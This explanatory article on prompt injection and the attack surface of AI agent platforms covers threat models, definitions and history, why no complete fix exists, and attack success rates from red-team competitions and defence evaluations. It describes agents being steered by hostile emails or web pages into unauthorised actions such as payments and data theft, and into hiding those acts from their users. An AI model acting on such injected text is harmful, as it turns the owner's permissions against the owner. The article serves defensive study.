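# Prompt injection and the wider attack surface of AI agent platforms

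## How agent platforms work and where attackers can reach them

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It can search the web, open files, run programs and send messages, often in a long series of steps that nobody checks individually. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The software around it, called the agent platform, supplies the tools, the memory, the accounts and the channels through which people or other programs can reach the agent. Practitioners have not agreed on a definition of "agent". *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses the word for any system that pursues a goal for its user using outside tools.

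Agents read text from strangers and act with their owners' permissions. An attacker may exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input to make it follow instructions that the people it works for did not give or want. Agent platforms are also ordinary software that holds passwords, listens on networks and loads other people's code, and attackers had ways into such software long before language models existed.

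### From language model to agent

Every agent is built around a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The platform first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. In Codex, the prompt is a list containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the folder the agent is working in, and finally the user's message. The platform sends this list to the model, which returns either a final reply or a tool call. A final reply ends the loop. A tool call is a short structured piece of text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The platform carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the list and sends the whole list back to the model. A single user request can take hundreds of these rounds.

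The owner's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of a file that a stranger wrote all reach the model in one stream of text. Codex gives each message a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The model has learned to use these roles, but no separate mechanism forces it to respect them.

When the user sends another message, Codex includes the earlier messages and tool results in the prompt again, so a web page that the agent fetched in the morning may still be there in the afternoon. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle at once. When the list of messages and tool results grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that represents the conversation so far.

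A language model is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes an agent as a stateless model with memory and tools added. It separates short-term memory, which holds the current task, from long-term memory, which survives the session. Long-term memory can be as simple as a text file of notes that the platform copies into later prompts.

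A personal assistant needs more components than a coding agent does. OpenClaw, an open-source platform for such assistants, connects a model to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other message channels, and stores the logins for them on the owner's computer. Some of these logins are tokens, long strings of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. The owner can change settings through a control panel in a web browser and install skills, which are third-party add-ons that usually mix written instructions with code. OpenClaw runs a public marketplace for skills called ClawHub. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* page lists the stages of a run as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, replies and persistence. This is Bolin's loop with a step for receiving messages added at the start and a step for saving records added at the end.

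### An example: one owner, one assistant

Suppose someone runs an agent platform on a home computer. The assistant reads the owner's email and any web page, runs commands on the computer, sends messages from the owner's accounts and keeps notes between sessions. The owner gives it orders through a chat app and has installed two skills, both written by strangers. One copies amounts from invoices into a spreadsheet, and the other manages the calendar. This is an ordinary setup. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes a personal assistant with a single trusted operator, and it lists running arbitrary commands, reading and writing files, and messaging anyone once it has WhatsApp access among the things the assistant can do.

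Security engineers begin with a threat model, which states what they want to protect and from whom, what those attackers can do, and which parts of the system to trust. For the assistant, they might want to protect the owner's mail from a stranger who can send email but cannot touch the computer, and they might trust the operating system. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises engineers to write down their assumptions, for example that the open-source code they build on contains nothing malicious, and then to ask what follows if an assumption is false. The choice of attacker makes a large difference. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes five: an outsider who messages the agent, an author of content that the agent reads, someone who tampers with a component such as a plugin, an insider with access to the settings, and someone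 who has taken over an outside service on which the agent relies. The simple threat model above covers only strangers who write to the assistant, so it leaves out the author of a skill.

The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put something into a system or take something out. The assistant's inbox is part of it because anyone who knows the address can write there. So is the assistant's ability to send messages, since the glossary entry *attack surface* from NIST, the US standards agency, includes points where an attacker could extract data. The surface grows with every part that a platform adds, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

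A trust boundary is a line in a system that data or requests may cross only after a check. OpenClaw has one at the chat app. By default, when an unknown person writes to the assistant, the platform replies with a short code that expires after an hour and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. Wibowo and Polyzos want designers to treat every memory store as a trust boundary too, checking what goes in and what comes out.

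Untrusted input is any content that someone outside the owner's control could have written or altered. A shop's website is untrusted input even if the shop is honest and the owner has used it for years, because the owner does not control what appears on it. According to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page, even if only the owner can message the assistant, the web pages, emails, documents and attachments it reads can carry hostile instructions.

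Least privilege and sandboxes can limit the damage. Least privilege is the rule that each component gets only the permissions its task needs. NIST's *least privilege* entry applies it to users and to programs acting for them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a calendar bot that breaks this rule because it can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts the files, network and programs a process can reach. The assistant's platform might run the invoice skill in a sandbox that contains one folder and has no network connection.

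A sandbox may not cover every part of an agent. In Codex, it covers the tool that runs commands, but third-party tools have to enforce their own limits, as Bolin notes. In OpenClaw, sandboxing is off until the owner turns it on.

### One request, step by step

A roofing firm has emailed an invoice. The owner uses the chat app to ask the assistant to compare the price with the one on the firm's website, file the invoice, add the date of the work to the calendar and tell a neighbour when to expect noise.

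1. The message arrives from the chat service, and the platform checks that it comes from the owner. This is the first point where something from outside enters. The check stops strangers, though it would not stop someone who had taken over the owner's chat account.

2. The platform assembles the prompt. Along with the owner's message go the standing instructions, the notes from earlier sessions and the written instructions of the two skills. Strangers wrote the skills. The notes are the assistant's own, but they may repeat sentences from an email or web page that it read weeks ago.

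3. The model requests an email search. The platform logs in with a stored token, finds the roofer's email and adds its text to the prompt. Whoever wrote that email has now put words in front of the model.

4. The model requests the invoice skill, and the skill's code opens the attachment. A stranger's program is now handling a stranger's file on the owner's computer. The program runs with whatever permissions the platform gives it, and what it does need not depend on anything the model has read.

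5. The model requests the firm's price page. The platform fetches it and adds the text, including any customer reviews that the page displays.

6. The model requests a command that moves the invoice into the accounts folder. The command's output comes back as text, and it contains the name of the file, which the sender chose.

7. The calendar skill adds an entry for the date and returns the other entries for that day. Some of these came from other people's invitations.

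8. The model requests a message to the neighbour, and the platform sends it from the owner's account. Here information leaves the system, and a reply may bring new text in. A narrow design would let the assistant write only to people whom the owner had named. OpenClaw's *Security* page states that agents with the messaging tool can, by default, send across conversations and across chat services.

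9. The model produces its final reply. The platform saves a note that the roofers come on Thursday, and writes a log of the session to disk.

Nothing has gone wrong, and the owner has saved fifteen minutes. But text or files from at least four outside parties (the roofer, the reviewers and the two skill authors) have reached the model or the computer. The note saved in the last step will outlast all of this material. When it appears in a later prompt, the email it was based on won't be included. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on a flawed premise in its memory long after the original source is gone.

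### The entry points

Attackers can also get in through parts of the system that the request did not visibly use. An attacker who copies a stored token can use the owner's email account without going through the assistant. The Australian Cyber Security Centre attributes such thefts to keys that organisations never change, share among several agents or protect poorly. An attacker who reaches the control panel can change what the assistant is allowed to do. On a standard installation, OpenClaw's panel accepts connections only from the same computer, but in the ready-made container images, which many people use to run software on rented servers, it accepts connections from other computers by default. The platform's own code and the many smaller packages it includes may also have flaws.

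The table lists the assistant's entry points. The last column shows which attacks work through text the model reads and which do not need the model.

| Entry point | Who could use it | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Anyone who passes the sender check, including a thief of the owner's account | Text the model reads |
| Email and attachments | Anyone who has the address | Text the model reads; files that programs open |
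| Web pages | The site's owner, people who post on it, anyone who breaks into it | Text the model reads |
| Files, calendar entries and command output | Whoever wrote or named the items | Text the model reads |
| Notes between sessions | Authors of anything the notes repeat; any program that can edit the notes | Text the model reads, in later sessions |
| The two skills | Their authors, or anyone who takes over an author's account | Text the model reads; code that runs on the computer |
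| Stored passwords and tokens | Anyone who obtains a copy | Direct use of the owner's accounts |
| Control panel | Anyone who can connect to it and get past its login | New settings, or orders in the owner's name |
| Platform software and updates | Anyone who finds a flaw or tampers with a component | Code that runs with the platform's permissions |

The rows in the table overlap. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a tampered tool is a source of both malicious code and injected text, because a tool's output goes straight into the prompt. Attackers can also use one entry point to open another. Text in an email might lead the assistant to send out a stored token, and someone who has stolen a token for the owner's file storage could use it to plant text that the assistant will read later.

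Security researchers and platform designers disagree about how to rank these entry points. Some think hostile text read by the model is the main threat to design against. Others give equal weight to stolen credentials, software flaws, malicious skills and careless settings. They also include the risk that an assistant oversteps while trying to do what its owner asked, which is not in the table because it needs no attacker.

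## What prompt injection is and why it has no complete fix

Prompt injection means placing unwanted instructions in a model's input, either directly or indirectly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines direct prompt injection as an attack in which a malicious user supplies the hostile text, while the companies behind the application and the model are honest. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's chatbot to reveal the shop's confidential instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text comes from an outside source that the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email, and the user may be the victim. The home assistant described earlier faces mostly indirect injection, since its owner has no reason to attack it.

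Definitions of prompt injection vary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* applies the term only to attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes attacks by the shop's customer.

Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which a user gets a model to break rules that its developer trained into it, such as the rule against explaining how to make a weapon. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, complained that people kept mixing up the two terms. By his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else. A jailbreak needs only a user and a model. The victims usually differ too, because a jailbreak gives users something the developer wanted to withhold,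 while an indirect injection makes an assistant act against its own user.

Plain misinformation contains no instruction. If the assistant repeats a review page's false claim that the roofing firm is bankrupt, it misinforms the owner, but it has still done the job the owner gave it.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to connect to a weather service. The service's website truthfully explains how to request an access key and which address to call. The assistant follows these instructions, although a stranger wrote them and the assistant found them in data. This is not prompt injection, because the owner wants it to follow them.

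A harder case is one Willison imagined in August 2026, in which a software package's setup instructions look ordinary but include a step that fetches a second package that steals data. He could not see how the automatic safety checks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would catch it. This is an injection because no owner would want the theft, but the owner did want the assistant to follow the setup steps, and nothing in their wording reveals the theft. Later that month, a reader objected that another attack on Claude Code was not classic prompt injection, because files the agent downloaded had caused the harm without the agent ever obeying a hostile instruction. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack".

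The second case is a false invoice that looks like the roofer's but gives somebody else's bank account. It contains no command to the assistant, so under the definition used here it is fraud, not prompt injection, and it could fool a human bookkeeper in the same way. Not all researchers draw the line there. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a collection of examples for testing injection detectors, includes some malicious samples that manipulate an agent without any explicit instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that separating instructions from data would not stop this sort of harm. An agent could ignore every outside instruction and still copy the wrong account number into a payment.

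In the third case, a colleague forwards a supplier's email and adds "can you sort this out?" The supplier wants a delivery address confirmed and, further down, a copy of a contract. The colleague may have read only the first half. Whether the request for the contract is an injection depends on what the colleague meant to endorse, and on whether the owner lets colleagues give the assistant work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, analyse such cases using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which the sender may pass it on. They apply the same five factors to an agent's actions, so the supplier's two requests must be judged separately. In their tests, agents sometimes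 treated permission for one request as permission for another in the same message.

Someone who saw only the text of the setup page, the invoice or the email could not tell whether it was an attack. They would also need to know who wrote it, whether it is true and what the owner wants.

### How the attack got its name

On 3 May 2022 the AI security company Preamble privately told OpenAI that users could override the instructions given to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble published its report on 22 September, when the problem was already known. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Jon Cefalu, one of Preamble's founders, with the private report and Riley Goodside with the first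 public demonstration, on Twitter that September. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence, and it followed the instruction in the sentence instead. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an old attack on databases.

In these early examples, the attacker typed the hostile text into the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks on innocent users, at a time when chatbots had just begun to search the web and read documents. They found that when Bing's chatbot read the page open in the user's browser, text hidden from the user on that page could steer it. They also described attackers sending hostile text by email, or tricking people into copying it from a website and pasting it into a chatbot. They argued that a model reading untrusted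 text is like a computer running a stranger's program.

### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A website might let visitors look up an order by typing a name. A careless programmer writes the fixed part of the query and pastes the visitor's text into the gap. The database receives a single string, and its parser, which works out the query's structure, uses quotation marks to find where the name starts and ends. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the parser treats it as the end of the name and reads the rest of the visitor's text as part of the query. The visitor may then be able to read other people's orders or delete them.

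A prepared statement, also called a parameterised query, prevents this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text. The program first sends the database the query with a placeholder for the name. The database parses the query to identify the command, the table and where the value belongs, and then inserts the visitor's text. Because parsing is already finished, the text cannot change the structure of the query. If a visitor types a command, the database searches for a customer with that name. The protection does not depend on recognising attacks, so it works equally well against new ones.

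Willison hoped for a similar fix, in which developers would give a model the instructions and the data as separate inputs. One OpenAI model already accepted them separately, but it still obeyed commands in the data. Four days after proposing the name, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought an equivalent of the prepared statement was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the way language models were then designed.

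The model doesn't keep the two inputs separate. It splits all text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a single table to convert each token into a list of numbers. The word "send" gets the same numbers in the owner's request as in a stranger's email. Many layers of calculation then combine the numbers from the whole prompt to predict the next token. No step fixes the structure of the task before the model reads the stranger's text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a parser can separate code from data in SQL because SQL has a formal grammar. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

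The roles platforms assign to messages do not restore the separation. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking more by a text's style than by its role label.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. Imagine an ideal observer who sees the model's internal numbers for a piece of text and has to guess whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

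P = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the numbers for trusted text differ from those for untrusted text. It is 0 if the two follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the ideal observer is wrong 5% of the time. The two always overlap somewhat at the model's first step, because the same words occur in instructions and in data. Pant and colleagues add that training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can write the same content in endlessly many ways. They conclude that nothing operating purely inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions about tools and memory depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how it is written.

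The theorem has limits. For the deeper layers, where the model has taken each word's context into account, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it, though they cite successful attacks as evidence. The theorem rules out a guarantee but gives no failure rate, so a model that failed once in ten million attempts would be consistent with it. It also does not apply to systems that process instructions and data separately or let an outside program decide which tool calls to allow, an approach that several research groups have tried.

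### The British argument: a deputy that anyone can confuse

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. Engineers who know how to fix SQL injection may expect a similar fix for prompt injection, warns its technical director for platforms research, David C (the agency does not publish his surname), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He writes that a model only predicts the next token and does not separate data from instructions. Developers can train models to prioritize instructions, mark which text is data, or scan for attacks, but in his view all of these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

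David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Suppose an office print service can open every file on the company's server. An employee who is not allowed to open the salary list asks the service to print it, and the service does so because it checks only its own permissions. The company can fix this by making the service check the employee's permissions, which works because every print job carries the sender's name.

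An assistant's tool calls carry no comparable name. When the model requests that the platform send a file, the cause might be the owner's message, a sentence in an email or both, and the request looks the same in each case. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model can use its tools. He also likes a suggestion from a discussion on X that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. He adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

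His wording is somewhat inconsistent. In one place he writes that the risk "can't be mitigated", and in another that there is a good chance it never will be in the way SQL injection was. The weaker statement has better support, because the fact that a model produces output by predicting tokens does not settle how well it can learn to tell an owner's request from a stranger's. In June 2026 Willison observed that training had made attacks on the leading models much harder. That is still far short of the protection prepared statements give against SQL injection.

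SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described. A complete fix existed, but many websites did not use it. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software, this time without a complete fix.

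### Is it more like a scam?

*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, March 2026) compares prompt injection to social engineering, which means manipulating people under false pretences. At first, an attacker could add an order to a Wikipedia article, and a model that read the article would often obey. As models became better at ignoring such orders, attackers began to write what looks like normal business correspondence, with a plausible reason for the request and a claim that the assistant has permission to carry it out. Filters that sort incoming text into hostile and harmless usually miss these messages. According to OpenAI, catching them is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

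An experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian partly supports this. They created 4,200 pairs of work emails, each pair identical except for one clause. In one version, that clause claimed that something, such as a company policy, authorized the assistant to act. Two injection detectors made by Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The detectors relied on typical attack phrases, which these emails lacked. A detector trained on claims of authority would probably do much better, but it still couldn't determine which claims were true.

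OpenAI suggests treating an agent like a customer service employee who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some of the lies to work, so it limits how much the employee can pay out. OpenAI has built similar limits into its own products. It also expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee would.

The technology news site The Decoder had already objected to an earlier version of this comparison. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, about the company's web browser, stated that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The Decoder called this misleading in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. It argued that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, which companies can address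 through training, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the model that is OpenAI's job to repair. The Decoder thinks the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that agents may fall for scams because people do.

This objection holds for some emails but not others. Suppose one email contains a passage written to look like a message from the owner. A human secretary would see that it is part of a stranger's email and ignore it, while a model might take it for a real order. The Decoder is right that people don't normally mistake a letter they are reading for their employer's voice. A second email, an example from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Neither the secretary nor the model can tell from the email whether that is true. Even if OpenAI repaired the flaw completely, the assistant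 would only know for certain that the claim came from the email.

The Decoder's argument about responsibility is stronger against the December post than against the later one. The December post ends with advice to users, such as limiting the accounts the agent can reach and avoiding broad requests. In the customer service comparison, the employer has to set the limits. The comparison omits a difference of scale, though. A lie that works on one employee may fail on the next, but an attacker who finds a message that fools one copy of a model can send it to every other copy.

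### Why an agent cannot ignore every instruction it finds

An assistant that obeyed only its owner and treated everything else as information could not do much. The roofer's website, for example, might require visitors to enter a postcode before it shows any prices. *AgentDyn* (2026), a security test for agents, gives the example of a checkout page that requires the customer to log in first. *AgentDyn* argues that most third-party instructions are harmless and help the agent finish its task, but earlier tests contained few of them. A defence could therefore score well on those tests simply by forcing the agent to stick to its original plan.

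*No More, No Less* (2026) measured how such defences affect agents' ability to complete tasks. It tested six prompt injection defences on three agents, using tasks in which the agents come across both instructions they need and irrelevant ones. All six defences made the agents less likely to follow the irrelevant instructions. But the defences that clean up incoming text also kept agents from using the helpful instructions, so the agents completed fewer tasks. Defences that only add markers or reminders interfered less with the helpful instructions but also blocked fewer of the irrelevant ones. The irrelevant instructions were not necessarily malicious, so the results are better evidence of how well agents can pick out what they need than of how well they would resist an attacker.

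A more flexible rule would be to follow only instructions that fit the owner's task. *AlignSentinel* (2026) proposes sorting input into text whose instructions conflict with the task, text whose instructions agree with it, and text with no relevant instructions. Existing detectors often treat the first two groups alike. The flexible rule would let the assistant log in at the checkout and would stop it from obeying an email that tells it to do something unrelated. It would not help with the travel refund, because the owner may have asked the assistant to pay approved refunds.

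Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. Whatever condition the rule sets, an attacker can claim it has been met, and an assistant that rejects all such claims will reject the true ones too. The argument applies only when the assistant can't check a claim. If it could look up the approval in the company's records or ask the head of department, it could pay the real refunds and refuse the false ones after some delay, as long as the attacker couldn't also write to those records. But for many ordinary claims there is nothing to look up. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email asking the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. An owner who doesn't want to answer such questions personally has to accept that the assistant will sometimes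 keep a real client waiting or act on a false claim.

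## How often injection attacks succeed in tests

Researchers usually measure how often prompt injection works by the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The rate depends heavily on what they count as a success and as an attempt. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in late 2025, published rates range from 0.5% to 63%. The 0.5% is an average over all attempts by hundreds of people, while the 63% is the chance that at least one of a hundred strong attacks works.

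### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The 0.5% comes from a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it with government AI institutes from Britain and the United States and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 participants, excluding duplicates, of which 8,648 succeeded.

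The participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or a shop's order system, in 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface with a mouse and keyboard. The published rates leave out four scenarios from a trial round. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

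An attack usually counted as a success only if it caused the harm and kept it hidden. A program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call. A language model then checked whether the agent's final reply was free of any sign of the injection or the harmful act. Nine scenarios used only one of these two checks.

Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. It carried out the harmful act in about 16% of attempts and passed the second check in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, but it passed the second check in only about a quarter of the cases where it carried out the harmful act, so it must have carried out the act in roughly 2% of attempts. The 2% is the more relevant figure for an owner who cares about a missed deadline whether or not the assistant admits to it.

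Attacks on Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, succeeded 1.0% and 1.3% of the time. General ability did not predict resistance well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 get similar scores on a test of hard science questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more. Success rates also varied with the kind of work the agent did. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents with tools, the group most like the home assistant, 3.1% against agents using a graphical interface, and 2.5% against coding agents.

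Participants knew much more than a stranger who emails the home assistant would. They saw the whole conversation up to where their text would appear, which tools the agent had used so far, and the exact action they had to cause. They could read the agent's response and revise their text before asking for a verdict. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters they normally run with their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, and warn against reading them as a measure of how often successful attacks happen in the real world.

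These rates are a reasonable ceiling for an outsider who knows little about the agent and sends it one message, but a weaker guide to what a patient specialist could do. The average includes clumsy attempts by beginners, while a few skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results, so an expert would probably beat the average. The rules also excluded attacks that develop over several exchanges.

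Successes grew almost in proportion to attempts, even against the most resistant models. If participants had been running out of ideas, each additional thousand attempts would have produced fewer successes, but this did not happen for any model. For a few models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, successes came faster for a while between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing an attack that had worked. The count includes repeated successes in the same scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 was successfully attacked at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

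Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The success rate was 45% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that improvement may come from the selection of attacks, because participants had developed some of them against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

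### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, larger competition that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. The similarity to the Arena's overall figure of 3.2% is a coincidence.

In 2025, an attack succeeded if it made the agent violate its policy, whether or not the agent hid anything. Participants could also type to the agent directly. In one scenario, the participant tried to make an agent shopping for a 14-year-old buy a gun. In another, a user tried to get a different patient's medical records. Some targets, such as getting an agent to write malicious code, are closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection. The total of 62,000 therefore includes both attacks by hostile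 users and attacks through hostile content.

Zou and colleagues also report the two routes separately, with success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. These rates are not directly comparable with the Arena's much lower ones, because they divided successes by user sessions, and a session evidently contained several attempts on average. The gap between the two routes is more informative than either rate. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised payment, the indirect rate was 36.8% and the direct rate 4.2%. Participants succeeded much more often when their text reached the agent as data than when they typed it as the user, although the two routes did not always involve the same scenarios.

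Every model in the competition violated its policy at least once for every type of harm that participants targeted. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the successful attacks to make Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark for comparing systems. Models failed on 20% to 60% of the targets with a single attack per target, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten.

### Published defences against attackers who adapt

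Both competitions tested models largely without added defences. To test defences, researchers often use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It gives an agent an ordinary job and simulated tools, such as email, a calendar and a bank account. The data that the agent reads includes an instruction from an attacker. AgentDojo measures whether the agent finishes the user's job and whether it follows the attacker's instruction.

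Many defences do very well against AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, but these attacks are static, meaning their text does not change in response to the defence. A real attacker who knows or guesses how a defence works can write a different attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence they face. In the automated versions, a program proposes texts, measures how well each one works and uses the best ones to produce more. More than 500 people also attacked the defences by hand.

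Two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and the automated attacks beat each one at least 96% of the time. The table shows the other ten, which were meant to stop prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Adds markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
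| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to screen text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to screen text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a small test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

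Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's static attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. In a subset of cases where Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans collectively succeeded every time.

These percentages are not comparable with the Arena's 0.5%. An automated attack tries many texts in each test case, so a rate of 95% means that the attacker eventually got through in 95% of cases. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, when testing screening models, fed the detector's confidence score back to the attack. They tested whether a defence could be beaten and did not try to measure how much effort it would take. They still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, because detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

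Every defence in the table is meant either to make a model harder to fool or to have a model detect the attack. The results are weak evidence about designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions about tools. The tests also used models from 2025 or earlier, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and developers have since trained newer models much more heavily to resist injection.

### Newer models

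With each major model, developers publish a system card, a document that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's cards break down injection results by the setting in which the agent works, the number of attempts and whether extra safeguards are on. Success rates vary widely by setting. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

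Web browsing was a weak point until recently. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, down from 50.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%. Two months later, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result is for Anthropic's own software, which normally includes safeguards, so it should probably be compared with the 0.5% rather than the 31.5%. Opus 4.8 had also scored zero in 129 browser environments with safeguards on and step-by-step reasoning off.

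Zero failures in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, that rate could be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. They are not a random sample, and an attacker would look for situations that the testers had not thought of.

The clearest evidence of progress comes from a newer benchmark for indirect prompt injection, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, it replaced the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models had come close to a perfect score there. Single attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Claude Opus 5. With 15 attempts, the rates were 5.5% and 2.0%. Both models faced the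 same test, so Opus 5 is harder to fool with these attacks. The results don't establish how it would fare against attacks written specifically for it. Nasr and colleagues showed that the published defences could perform differently against such attacks.

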